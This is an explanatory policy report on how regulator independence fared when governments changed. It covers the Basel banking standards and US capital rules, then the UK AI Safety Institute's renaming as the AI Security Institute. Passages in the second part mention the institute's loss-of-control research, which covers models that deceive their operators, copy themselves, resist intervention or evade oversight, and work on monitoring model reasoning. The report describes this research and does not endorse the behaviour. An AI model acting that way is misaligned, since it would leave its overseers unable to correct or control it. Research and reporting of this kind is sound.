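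Much of this adoption is partial. By 2008, Colombia had adopted six of the ten components of Basel II, and Madagascar had adopted one. In a separate paper, Jones and Zeitz call implementation in countries outside the Basel Committee "shallow and highly selective" and attribute this largely to the complexity of the standards.

Politicians sometimes want regulators to adopt international standards. Making Finance Work for Africa's *Basel standards and developing countries* reports that politicians in Ghana, Rwanda and Kenya promoted Basel II and III as part of their plans to build financial centres. A regulator in such a country doesn't need protection from ministers to adopt the standards, but it might need that protection if a later government dropped the plan.

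Researchers disagree about how much markets contribute to convergence. Chey (2007), in *Do markets enhance convergence on international standards?*, used South Korea's and Taiwan's experience with the 1988 Accord to challenge the view that market pressure makes countries converge. Mitchell (2021), in *The Power of Delay*, compared when the Committee's own members put the parts of Basel III into effect between 2011 and 2019. Countries where firms rely more on banks than on capital markets for finance were quicker to adopt the parts that suited their banks and slower to adopt the rest. Mitchell argues that governments in these countries protect their banks even without lobbying, because the economy needs the credit.

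### The Basel Committee's grades

The Basel Committee's reviews of national rules, which began in 2012, grade each component and each country on a four-level scale from compliant to non-compliant. The third grade was "materially non-compliant" until October 2025, when the Committee softened it to "partially non-compliant" to make the order of the grades clearer.

In December 2014 the Committee published its assessments of the two largest jurisdictions, the EU and the US. Mondaq's *The Basel Committee assesses the EU implementation of the Basel capital framework* and *The Basel Committee issues report assessing the US implementation* list the grades by component, and Central Banking's *Basel Committee* gives the overall results.

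| | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | 8 components | 7 components |
| Largely compliant | 4 | 4 |
| Materially non-compliant | 1: banks' internal ratings of credit risk | 2: securitisation; standardised approach to market risk |
| Non-compliant | 1: counterparty credit risk | None |
| Overall | Materially non-compliant | Largely compliant |

The EU's worst grade came from an exemption for certain derivatives, as Regulation Tomorrow reported. Basel III requires banks to hold capital against the risk that a derivative loses value because the other party becomes less creditworthy. EU legislators waived this requirement for derivatives with many non-financial companies, pension funds and governments, which would otherwise have paid more to hedge their risks.

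In the United States, the securitisation problem also began with legislators. Basel's rules for securitisations, which are bundles of loans that banks sell to investors in slices, relied on credit ratings. After highly rated securities failed in the 2008 crisis, Congress barred regulators from using such ratings in their rules. The regulators were legally independent but still bound by acts of Congress, so they had to write their own formula, and its results did not always match Basel's.

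The European Commission defended the EU's record in its *Statement On Basel Regulatory Consistency Assessment Of Basel III implementation* (2014), pointing out that the EU applies a single set of rules to all of its 8,000 banks, although the Committee designed the standards for large international ones. This is a fair point about coverage, but it does not explain why the large banks needed the derivatives exemption. Bruegel's *The European Union is the global laggard on Basel III* suggested that the European Central Bank could itself improve compliance in the short term, but that a lasting remedy would require new EU legislation.

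The Committee's reviews can change national rules when the officials under review also have the power to amend them. In October 2026 South Korea received the top grade for its leverage ratio, which requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposures, without risk weights. It scored higher than the United Kingdom and Canada. According to the Korean news report *은행 과도한 빚 막는 한국의 자본규제가 국제 평가서 최고 등급 받았다* (이, 2026), the country's supervisor amended its detailed rules during the assessment to fix points that needed work. The supervisor could do this quickly because the changes did not have to go through the legislature.

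Adoption of the most recent standards has been slow but broad. The final parts of Basel III were due on 1 January 2023. The Basel Committee reports that by 30 September 2026 three quarters of its members had published all the necessary rules, but only 47% had them fully in effect. The revised rules for credit risk were in force in about 85% of member jurisdictions, and those for market risk in just over 40%. The United States was among the late members, and its 2026 proposal set no deadline for banks to comply (Bautzer and Wilkes, 2026, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*). The Committee does not expect to publish grades for the American and European versions of the revised risk weights until 2029.

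The grades are also limited because they compare written rules and largely leave out how supervisors apply them. In the late 1990s, Japan formally met the 1988 Accord but let weak banks count expected future tax savings as capital. A bank that kept making losses would owe no tax and so have no tax savings, which means this capital would have disappeared when the bank needed it.

### Three standards and a change of government

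Australia kept its Basel III rules intact after a change of governing party. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority, a statutory agency separate from the central bank, put the rules into effect in January 2013 under a Labor government. A conservative coalition won the election that September. The following March, the Basel Committee graded Australia's rules compliant, and the Authority later asked the largest banks for considerably more capital than the minimum. This is what one would expect if independence protects the rules from changes of government. But the large banks also had their own reasons to accept the rules, because they borrow heavily from foreign investors who want to see strong capital ratios.

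Brazil's rules also lasted, with much less legal protection. The National Monetary Council, on which two ministers could outvote the central bank's governor, issued them in 2013. The president could dismiss the governor at will until a 2021 law introduced fixed terms. The capital rules took effect on schedule, in stages from October 2013 to January 2019. During that period, Congress removed a left-wing president from office, her successor appointed a new central bank governor, and voters then elected a far-right president.

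In the United States, regulators applied a Basel standard to fewer banks after the presidency changed party. The liquidity coverage ratio requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold assets to survive 30 days of heavy withdrawals. US agencies adopted it in 2014 under President Obama, with a lighter version for medium-sized banks. After the 2016 election, President Trump filled vacancies at the Federal Reserve and the other agencies, and in 2018 Congress passed a law, with some Democratic votes, that eased the rules for all but the largest banks. In 2019 the agencies exempted most banks with less than $250 billion in assets from the ratio. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in a run in March 2023, was among the banks exempted.

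The 2019 change did not clearly breach the Basel standard, which covers only internationally active banks. The largest US banks still had to meet the ratio in full. But the Federal Reserve had the same legal independence in 2019 as in 2014. The new majority used ordinary appointments and an ordinary statute, and no one had to dismiss or instruct a regulator.

### Separating independence from market pressure

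Many countries with independent supervisors are also home to large international banks. Those banks need foreign licences and funding, which are easier to get if their home country follows the Basel standards. When such a country complies, its record alone cannot show whether independence or market pressure was the cause.

The Basel Committee found some countries compliant with Basel III even though their regulators had little legal independence. The World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014) lists Singapore, China and Brazil among the countries found compliant by mid-2014. When the Committee assessed Singapore in 2013, the country's finance minister chaired the central bank that supervised its banks. China's bank supervisor answered to the State Council, the country's cabinet. The EU, whose central bank has some of the strongest legal protection in the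 world, received a much worse grade. Independence was therefore not necessary for compliance, at least on paper. Of the three compliant countries, only Brazil had a change of governing party, so it is the most useful case for judging whether compliance survives one.

Comparing the same jurisdiction at different times holds many other factors constant. Between Basel II and Basel III, the United States went from failing to comply to largely complying, and the EU did the reverse. The legal independence of the Federal Reserve and the European Central Bank changed too little in those years to explain this. A better explanation is which banks stood to lose from each accord.

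Independence could still have a smaller effect. *Basel III adoption gap widens as Turkey and India stall* reports that Turkey and India were furthest behind on the final Basel III rules in September 2025, with none of the rules fully in effect in either country. Turkey's president has dismissed several central bank governors since 2019, which fits the argument that independence protects the standards. But a separate agency regulates Turkey's banks, and the United States was also behind schedule.

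A better test would follow countries that strengthened their supervisors' legal protection at different times, and compare how well Basel rules survived changes of government before and after each reform. None of the studies above does this. The closest evidence is in *Electoral Cycles in Macroprudential Regulation* (Müller, 2022), which covers 221 elections in 58 countries between 2000 and 2014. Limits on mortgages and consumer credit were systematically looser before elections, especially where regulators had close ties to politicians. This supports the view that distance from politicians helps regulators resist political pressure. However, countries had mostly chosen these rules for themselves, without any commitment to foreign regulators. There was also little evidence that central banks resisted the pressure better than other regulators, although they usually have stronger legal protection.

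## How did American politics rewrite the Basel rules all the same?

American regulators helped to negotiate the last part of Basel III, which the Basel Committee agreed in December 2017, but American banks still do not have to follow it. In July 2023 US regulators proposed rules that would have raised the largest banks' capital requirements by almost a fifth. Together with related changes, the replacement they proposed in March 2026 would cut those requirements by about 5%. The Federal Reserve's governors kept their legal protection from dismissal throughout, and the Supreme Court upheld it in June 2026.

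### From a large increase to a small cut

The Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency write the main American capital rules together. They publish a proposal, invite comments and later vote on a final rule. Banks follow the old rules until that vote.

The agencies said in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposed rules to strengthen capital requirements* (2023) that they wanted their plan to carry out the 2017 agreement and to strengthen banks after the failures of March 2023, which included Silicon Valley Bank. Large banks would no longer use their own models to set capital for credit risk. They would also need more capital against trading losses, and capital against operational risk, meaning losses from events such as fraud, lawsuits and computer failures. The plan covered banks with at least $100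 billion in assets.

According to the law firm Orrick (2023), the agencies estimated that these banks would need 16% more common equity tier 1 capital, the highest-quality kind. For the nine largest, the figure was about 19%. Some of this increase went beyond what Basel requires. *Federal Banking Agencies Propose Increased Capital Requirements for Large Banks* (2023), an analysis by the law firm Jones Day, called this gold-plating. The risk weights for home mortgages, for instance, were 20 percentage points above the Committee's. Regulators could therefore soften the plan considerably and still meet the Basel minimum.

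The rewriting began before the presidency changed hands. In September 2024, Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, the governor who leads its work on bank rules, described a milder version of the rules in *The Next Steps on Capital* (Barr, 2024). Capital requirements would rise by 9% at the eight American global systemically important banks (G-SIBs), whose failure would do the most damage. According to Orrick (2024), requirements would rise by 3 to 4% at other large banks, and banks with $100 billion to $250 billion in assets would be exempt from almost all the new rules.

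The agencies never formally issued that version. Donald Trump won the presidential election in November, and in January 2025 Barr announced that he would give up the vice chair's post but stay on the Board as an ordinary governor. The Fed said it would not take up major rules until a successor was in place. In June the Senate confirmed Michelle Bowman, who had voted against the 2023 proposal, to succeed him.

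The agencies started again in March 2026 with three proposals, described in the Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026). One would apply the last part of Basel III to the largest banks. Another would lower requirements for most other banks. The third, from the Fed alone, would change the surcharge, an extra capital requirement for G-SIBs. Freshfields' *Basel III Endgame Take Two* points out that only the eight G-SIBs and one other bank would have to use the new Basel rules, far fewer than in 2023.

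On 1 December 2026, Bowman told Congress that the Fed should vote on final rules that month, according to Schroeder's *Fed set to finalize ‘Basel’ bank capital rules by end of year* (2026). EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (2026) noted that Bowman gave no new estimate of their effect, so the March figures are the latest available. They come from *Basel III proposal, GSIB surcharge proposal, and standardized approach proposal*, a staff memo to the Board by Aiken, Barger and colleagues (2026).

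The table shows how much each plan would change the common equity tier 1 capital that banks must have. The last column applies the change to a bank that needs $100 of such capital under the existing rules.

| Plan | Rules included in the estimate | Banks | Change | New requirement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Basel package | All with $100 billion or more | +16% | $116.00 |
| July 2023 | Basel package | Nine largest | +19% | $119.00 |
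| September 2024 | Basel package and surcharge | Eight G-SIBs | +9% | $109.00 |
| March 2026 | Basel package | Nine largest | +1.4% | $101.40 |
| March 2026 | Basel package and surcharge | Nine largest | −2.4% | $97.60 |
| March 2026 | Basel package, surcharge and stress tests | Nine largest | −4.8% | $95.20 |

Each estimate starts from the rules in force at the time, so small differences between years mean little. For the Basel package alone, the increase at the nine largest banks shrank from 19% to 1.4%.

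### How far the new version departs from Basel

The Basel part of the 2026 package would still raise requirements slightly. The cuts come from rules that the United States added on top of Basel. The Fed calculates each G-SIB's surcharge with both the Basel method and a stricter American formula, then applies the higher result. The proposal would relax the American formula. The Fed also sets each large bank's capital buffer using annual stress tests, which estimate the bank's losses in a severe recession. That buffer cannot fall below the 2.5% set by Basel.

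The Fed's staff planned some of these cuts to offset increases in the Basel package. Aiken and colleagues explain that the package would raise requirements for trading and operational risk, while the changes to the stress tests would lower them by a similar amount. The United States could thus adopt a stricter Basel rule and leave the total requirement for those risks roughly unchanged. Reviewers who compare only the Basel rules would miss the offset.

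Barr, still a governor, voted against all three proposals. In the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Open Board Meeting* (2026), he counts more than 20 material departures from Basel that lower capital requirements, and warns of a "race to the bottom" if other countries copy them.

One of them concerns banks' own models of trading risk. Basel doesn't let a model reduce a bank's requirements below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. Suppose the standard method gives a requirement of $10 and the bank's model gives $6. If trading were the bank's only business, Basel would require $7.25. The American proposal has no such floor, so $6 would be enough. If the model instead gave $12, the proposal would cap the requirement at $10.

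The American proposal also departs from Basel on ordinary lending. Where national law bars the use of credit ratings, Basel allows a 65% risk weight for a financially strong company only if its securities trade on an exchange. The proposal drops that condition, so a $100 loan to a strong but unlisted company would need $5.20 of capital at the 8% minimum, instead of $8 under Basel. Bowman defended this as an adjustment to American law, since foreign banks can rely on ratings for such companies and American banks cannot.

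Fed staff told the Board that the proposal as a whole was still stricter than Basel, mainly because it ends the use of banks' own models for credit risk. This claim and Barr's count can both be right, because the staff assessed the whole package while Barr listed its parts. The Basel Committee's grading is closer to Barr's approach, because extra strictness in one component cannot make up for a gap in another. The United States could therefore receive poor grades for trading risk and securitisation even if its banks have more capital than Basel requires.

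Regulators also eased an American addition to the leverage ratio in November 2025. Staff told the Board that this change and all the 2026 proposals would together lower requirements for tier 1 capital, a slightly broader category, by about $117 billion across the banking system, or a little under 6% of the tier 1 capital that banks have. Staff expected the added risk of bank failures to be immaterial. The rating agency Fitch warned that gradual easing could erode banks' buffers, though it did not foresee a sharp drop in the near term, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Regulators Unveil Plans to Ease Big Bank Capital Rules*.

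### How politics reached the regulators

The banking industry had the earliest effect. Banks paid for television advertisements against the 2023 plan, some during American football games, and argued that it would make mortgages and business loans more expensive. Mortgage lenders and some civil rights groups made similar objections on behalf of first-time buyers. Trade associations also threatened to sue. In *Fed's Barr unveils sweeping bank capital plan changes after pushback, delays*, Schroeder wrote that the Fed had faced "intense Wall Street opposition" before Barr announced the softer plan in September 2024.

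A threat to sue sways an independent agency as much as any other agency. American courts can strike down a rule if the agency has not explained its reasoning or answered serious objections. In June 2024 the Supreme Court made such cases easier to win by ending judges' deference to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Banks had complained that the agencies based the 2023 plan on data that outsiders could not check. In 2026 the Fed published aggregated data with its proposals.

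In December 2024, while Joe Biden was still president, the Fed announced that it would rework the stress tests, citing changes in the law. Banking and business groups carried out their threat to sue the next day anyway. The Board approved the reforms by six votes to one in September 2026 (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). As proposed, the changes to the tests account for half of the 4.8% cut.

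Congress applied pressure without passing a law. Members of both parties criticised the 2023 plan at hearings and in letters. Brookings' *The Basel III endgame* (2024) reports that Barr and Jerome Powell, then the Fed's chair, responded by promising "broad and material" changes. The electoral calendar added to the pressure. Under the Congressional Review Act, a new Congress can cancel rules that agencies completed late in the previous session, with simple majorities and the president's signature. The agency may not then issue a similar rule without new legislation. In 2024 this applied to rules completed after about the start of August, so by September it was too late to protect a final Basel rule from the next Congress.

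Appointments changed who wrote the proposals. In 2023 the Fed's Board approved the plan four to two, with Bowman and Christopher Waller against, and the FDIC approved it three to two, with Travis Hill among the opponents, according to RegReport's *Banking agencies propose stricter capital requirements, seek comments by Nov. 30* (2023). By March 2026 Bowman was the Fed's vice chair for supervision and Hill chaired the FDIC. The vice chair develops the rules that the other governors vote on, so a new vice chair can change what the Board considers even if its members stay the same.

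At the Fed, however, appointments never gave opponents of the 2023 plan a majority. Powell, Barr, Philip Jefferson and Lisa Cook, who had supported the plan, still held four of the seven seats in March 2026 and together could have blocked the new package. Three of them voted to publish it, although Jefferson and Cook said they would judge the final rules on their merits. The only new member since 2023 was Stephen Miran, a former White House economic adviser, who wanted to know how requirements could fall further.

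President Trump also tried to bring independent agencies under closer White House control. Executive Order 14215, signed on 18 February 2025, requires them to submit important rules to the White House's regulatory review office before publishing them. They must consult the White House on their priorities, and the president's budget director sets performance standards for their heads. Their staff may not advance a reading of the law that contradicts the president's or the attorney general's.

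The order exempts the Federal Reserve's monetary policy but not its "supervision and regulation of financial institutions". On the order's terms, the same seven governors can vote on interest rates without White House review, but their capital rules are subject to it. Even if the Fed resisted, a capital rule that it writes with two other agencies could still reach the White House through them. But the order does little to explain the retreat from the 2023 plan, because Barr had softened the plan five months before Trump signed the order, and Bowman and Waller had opposed the plan from the start.

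### The Supreme Court and the Federal Reserve

In August 2025 Trump became the first president to try to fire a Fed governor when he moved to dismiss Cook, citing alleged false statements on mortgage documents. This was the sharpest attack on the Fed's independence, though it was unrelated to Basel. Lower courts kept Cook in office, and the Supreme Court ruled on her case on 29 June 2026, the same day it decided a wider case about independent agencies.

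That case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, concerned a member of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The Court ruled six to three that Congress could not protect the commissioners from dismissal, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had allowed such protection, as Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* explains. The majority treated the Fed differently. Chief Justice Roberts named it as an example of an office that does not necessarily exercise executive power, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026).

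In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the Supreme Court voted five to four to leave Cook in office while the lawsuit continues. The president had not given Cook notice of the evidence and a chance to answer it, which the Federal Reserve Act requires. The majority also held that courts can review the president's reasons, that "cause" for dismissal is a substantial threshold, and that this protection is constitutional. A president may not use a minor lapse as a pretext for choosing a more agreeable governor. But the Court did not decide whether the allegations against Cook were true or would justify dismissal, and Trump may try again with the proper procedure.

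The ruling protects the Fed's independence less securely in bank supervision than in monetary policy. The majority relied on the history of American central banking since the 1780s and on the principle that politicians should not interfere with monetary policy. In a footnote, it upheld the Fed's structure "with its existing enforcement authorities", but declined to say that Congress could add regulatory powers with only a weak connection to monetary policy. Jones Day's *SCOTUS Except for Federal Reserve Board, For-Cause Removal Provisions Governing Independent Agencies* (2026) interprets this as a ban on adding such powers, but the footnote does not go that far.

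Justice Barrett, in dissent, asked whether all the Fed's regulatory powers are connected closely enough to monetary policy, and what happens if they are not. In a passage quoted by Talking Points Memo, she also saw a "serious tension" between the two rulings. If an agency exercises executive power whenever it enforces a law against private parties, as the Court held in *Slaughter*, then examining and fining banks looks like executive power too. For now, a governor's protection from dismissal covers the whole job, so a president cannot lawfully dismiss one over a vote on capital rules. The FDIC and the Comptroller's office have no similar central banking history to support an exception.

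These rulings came three months after the Board's vote on the Basel package. Cook voted while the president was trying to remove her from office. The Court observed that a governor who could be fired on a pretext would have that threat in mind when deciding "what to say and how to vote". There is no sign that the threat influenced Cook in March. She supported publishing the proposals but criticised several parts, including the lower requirements for mortgage business.

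### The exit from the climate network

No one had to be dismissed for the Fed to leave an international body. The Network for Greening the Financial System is a group of central banks and supervisors that studies how climate change affects banks and the economy. Eight institutions founded it in 2017, and its recommendations are not binding. The Fed joined in December 2020, after Trump had lost that year's election, and left on 17 January 2025, three days before he returned to office. The Fed said the network's work had broadened into matters outside the Fed's legal mandate. The Comptroller's office left the following month.

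No president ordered the Fed to leave, and no court or legislature had to approve. Republicans in Congress had long objected to its membership, and Powell had said in 2023 that the Fed would not become a "climate policymaker", so the official explanation may be sincere. But the timing suggests that the governors wanted to remove a source of conflict before the new administration arrived. The Fed's independence let them make that choice themselves, but it also meant that no one outside the Fed could hold them to their earlier decision to join.

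The network carried on with well over a hundred members. It lost American data and expertise, but its main products, such as climate scenarios for testing banks, do not depend on every large country taking part. A capital standard is more vulnerable to an American retreat, because banks elsewhere compete with American ones.

### Delays in Britain and the EU

British and European authorities responded to American uncertainty by postponing their own rules. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, had planned to apply its rules from 1 January 2026. In January 2025, after consulting the Treasury, it moved the date to 1 January 2027 to wait for American plans to become clearer. It also cited competitiveness and growth, which Parliament had made a secondary objective in 2023. It later gave banks until 2028 to apply the rules on using their own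 models to measure trading risk. It kept 1 January 2030 as the date for full implementation, which shortened the transition.

The EU applied the package on 1 January 2025, the date set in its own law, except for the rules on trading risk, which the European Commission postponed to 2026 and then to 2027. EU legislators had given the Commission power to delay those rules by up to two years if other major jurisdictions did not follow. In late 2025 the Commission also consulted on softening them for up to three years once they took effect.

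The British authority has much more legal protection than the Commission's financial services officials, who work for a political body, yet both delayed for similar reasons. This fits David Singer's argument about competitiveness, since strict rules are harder to defend at home once the largest financial centre hesitates to adopt them. The EU's delays were narrower because most of the package was already law and only new legislation could have stopped it.

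### Did independence fail, or did it slow the revision?

The case for failure starts with the 2024 election, which changed the leadership of the Fed's supervisory work. A much weaker proposal followed, and the banks that had opposed the original plan got most of what they wanted. Supervision also weakened. Barr told the Board that the Fed had cut its supervisory staff by more than 30%, a change that needs no public comment and does not show up in a comparison of written rules.

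The planned increase in requirements for the largest banks fell from 19% to 9% before the election, under the officials who had proposed it. That was about half of the total fall, and lobbying and the risk of defeat in court explain it better than the change of government does. Some of the governors who accepted the 2026 package were neither newcomers nor Trump appointees. Legal protection left the governors free to refuse it, but most thought it reasonable to put the package out for comment.

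Some evidence suggests that independence slowed and narrowed the revision. The vice chair for supervision must be a member of the Board. Because Barr gave up the title but kept his seat, the president had no vacancy to fill and chose from the sitting governors. Barr was also still able to vote against the package, and he publicly listed its departures from Basel. The rules were still not final almost two years after the inauguration.

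Much of that delay, however, comes from the law on rule-making, which requires public notice and comment whether or not an agency is independent. The Comptroller, whom the president can remove, had to follow the same procedure. Delay also hurt the Basel rules at times, since slow procedure and a divided leadership kept Barr from completing a stricter rule in time. The three agencies acted together on a joint text, so their experience cannot show how much the Fed's stronger protection added. Independence probably affected who could vote and how soon more than it affected the content of the rules.

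The commitment itself also proved fairly durable. The 2026 proposals keep the minimum ratios of 4.5% and 8%, and Powell presented the Basel part as a way to "fulfill our commitment". The commitment also benefits American banks. Barr pointed out that foreign regulators are more willing to accept them if their home rules look strong, and Cook argued that taking part in international standard-setting helps them compete on equal terms.

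The United States also kept its four seats on the Basel Committee, which was not among the 66 international organisations that Trump ordered the country to leave in January 2026. But at the March meeting, Bowman said it would be questionable whether the United States should take part if the Committee ever demanded "blind adherence" without regard to national differences.

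## What changed when the UK institute took the name of security?

The UK institute lacked the kind of legal protection that the Federal Reserve's governors have. On 14 February 2025 the responsible minister, Peter Kyle, announced at a conference in Munich that the AI Safety Institute was now the AI Security Institute. Kyle removed bias from its remit and added a team on crime. Most of its other work continued, including research on whether people could lose control of advanced AI. Its tasks had changed more in 2023, when the Conservatives were in power and it was still a taskforce.

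### From taskforce to institute

In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce to work on the general-purpose models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Its job, according to the government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, was to accelerate the UK's own capability in this technology. Safety research soon became more prominent. In *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, the government put it at the centre of the taskforce's work and promised the taskforce the same speed and delegated authority that the Vaccine Taskforce had during the Covid-19 pandemic.

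When the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, its remit narrowed to safety research and the evaluation of models. The taskforce's other main tasks, finding uses for AI in the public sector and strengthening Britain's AI capabilities, stayed with the host department, DSIT, as Markson (2023) reported in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*. The body's purpose had changed from helping Britain build AI to testing the AI that companies build, within seven months and under one prime minister.

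The new mandate appeared in DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), a policy paper that the government presented to Parliament. It lists four subjects for early evaluations:

- dual-use capabilities, meaning those that could help someone carry out a cyberattack, make a weapon or spread disinformation
- societal impacts, including psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, bias and discrimination
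- the strength of the safeguards that are supposed to prevent misuse
- loss of control, for example through models that deceive their operators, copy themselves or resist attempts to intervene.

The paper was a statement of government policy and had no legal force. It also left the institute free to "adjust its activities within the scope of its headline mission", which was to minimise surprise from rapid advances in AI. A later minister could therefore change the institute's priorities without repealing a law.

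### What the election changed

Labour won the general election of July 2024, and Kyle became technology secretary. Wider AI policy soon shifted. eWeek described Sunak's approach as cautious and the new prime minister, Keir Starmer's, as more business-friendly. The autumn Budget raised DSIT's research and development budget by 8.5% in real terms. The institute kept its old name and founding paper for seven months after the election.

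The renaming came three days after the end of an international AI summit in Paris, where the UK and the United States refused to sign the declaration. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* treats that refusal as the first sign of a new British strategy. A new US administration had also taken office in January. American influence is plausible, but Kyle gave domestic reasons. He told Parliament that the new name described the work better and matched what the public expected of such a body.

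A Labour minister made the decision, so the change of party may have been a cause. But a Conservative minister would have had the same power, and the institute's next major change came without an election. In July 2026 Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister, broke up DSIT and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. In the House of Lords, Lionel Tarassenko asked for assurances that the institute would keep its momentum. He warned that such a reorganisation takes twelve months, "an eternity in AI", according to Computer Weekly.

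### The founding paper and the 2025 statements

The government explained the renaming in three documents. On the day, it published a press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science and technology committee, and made a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (Kyle, 2025).

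| Subject | Founding paper, November 2023 | Statements of February 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyberattacks | First of four evaluation subjects | Main examples of the institute's work | Kept, more prominent |
| Crime | Cybercrime among the misuse risks | New criminal misuse team with the Home Office; fraud and child sexual abuse among the concerns | Expanded |
| Defence | Help from defence and security specialists | Partnership with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory | More explicit |
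| Bias and discrimination | Part of "societal impacts" | Outside the institute's focus | Dropped |
| Freedom of speech | No mention | Outside the institute's focus | Never included |
| Psychological harm, privacy, manipulation | Part of "societal impacts" | No mention | Unclear |
| Loss of human control | Fourth evaluation subject | Missing from the press release, present in the letter and written statement | Kept |
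| Open models | In scope | A "leading role" in testing models, "open or closed" | Kept, more prominent |

Bias is the only subject the government clearly removed. In the founding paper, it had promised to evaluate biased outputs and systemic discrimination, and had suggested tools to check training data for bias. Freedom of speech was never one of the institute's subjects, so excluding it had little practical effect.

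The three documents differ on whether anything changed. According to the press release, the institute "will not focus on bias or freedom of speech", which is a decision about the future. In the written statement, Kyle said that its work "doesn't centre on" these subjects and that the new name reflected "the priorities they have always focussed on". The founding paper contradicts this last claim, at least as a description of the original plan.

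Kyle's version may be closer to what the institute did. In October 2023 it named Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in algorithmic bias, as a research director. In its progress report of early 2024, the AI Safety Institute announced that she would now collaborate with it in other ways. One appointment is weak evidence, but it suggests that work on bias may have become a lower priority under the Conservatives.

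The additions were also smaller than the press release implied. The founding paper already covered cybercrime and included a promise to cooperate with the defence and security services. Kyle's letter describes the defence laboratory as an existing partner that works with the institute's scientists to assess whether models could help with dangerous science. The criminal misuse team was new, and one of its first subjects was the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

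The press release didn't mention loss of control, which misled some readers. Infosecurity Magazine concluded that the institute would now concentrate on countering cyber threats. The letter and the written statement corrected this. In both, Kyle cited the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, on the possibility of risks "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. In the written statement, he called the institute "critical" to work on such risks.

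The new name does not fit DSIT's earlier definitions. In 2023 the department defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, theft and leaks, and AI safety as understanding, preventing and mitigating harm from AI, whether deliberate or accidental. By those definitions, testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon is safety work. Kyle used "security" more broadly, to mean protection from serious dangers to the country and its people, and counted loss of control among future security risks. This broad meaning let most of the old programme continue under the new name.

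### Budget and research after the renaming

Kyle promised in the press release that the institute's work "won't change". Its budget partly supports this. In April 2025, DSIT (2025) allocated it £66 million for 2025/26 and called this "continued investment". In October, DSIT (2025) published plans to "maintain current operations" with £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in total. That was a 9% cut in cash terms, and a larger one after inflation. The plans also tested the Conservatives' 2023 promise to continue the taskforce's 2024/25 level of funding every year to the end of the decade, as long as the institute could show it still needed the money.

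The government changed course a year later, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing, research and technical standards. The announcement gives no period for this spending. If all of it falls within the four years of the earlier plan, the total rises by half, from £240 million to £360 million. These figures do not suggest that the renaming was a step towards winding the institute down. They do show how much ministers can raise or cut its planned income within a year.

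The AI Security Institute still studies much of what it studied before the name change. In November 2026, its website lists seven examples of its research: cyber misuse, safeguards, alignment, control, autonomy, human influence and societal resilience. Alignment research looks for ways to make AI systems reliably behave as people intend, and control research looks for ways to oversee systems that may not. The work on autonomy examines whether models can do AI research, copy themselves and evade control. The founding paper listed almost the same abilities under loss of control. Manipulation, which the 2025 statements did not mention, reappears under human influence.

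The list of seven omits both bias and chemical and biological weapons. The government still treats those weapons as a central concern, so the list is clearly incomplete, but the absence of bias is consistent with the decision to drop it.

The institute also funds outside research. In March 2025, weeks after the renaming, it opened a Challenge Fund for researchers and non-profits worldwide, which DSIT (2025) described in terms of "tangible security solutions". Its larger programme, the Alignment Project, is worth up to £27 million, according to a March 2026 parliamentary answer by the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*. That money comes from a group of funders, not only from the institute's budget. Narayan also confirmed that the institute was studying abilities that could help AI evade human control and models' tendency to act against their developers' intentions.

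The best evidence that this work survived is a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) sent to Burnham on 29 November 2026, 21 months after the renaming. The institute warned that AI companies were using AI to build their next models. It said that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though it said it was highly uncertain. Burnham read this passage to a parliamentary committee, and Byrne (2026) reproduces it in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The institute also warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

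In response to the letter, Burnham asked the institute to publish it and called for international agreement that humans must always keep control of AI. The institute will also publish details of proposed international standards, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). Burnham, a Labour prime minister, credited Sunak with founding the institute and called it a "global asset".

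Two publications from December 2026 show the same mix of subjects. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* tests whether models can break into a simulated company network, which fits the new name. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* examines how far people can still check a model by reading its reasoning, which is part of the institute's original work on loss of control.

None of this shows how the institute divides its staff and money between subjects. Research on loss of control clearly continued, but its share of those resources could have risen or fallen.

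### The critics and the government's reply

Critics objected to the renaming for different reasons. The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported fears that the government was moving from "safety" to "national security". Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies the social effects of data and AI, objected to the loss of bias work. He told LBC that a range of harms the government had promised to tackle through the institute could go unaddressed, and that it was unclear whether any plan to deal with them remained.

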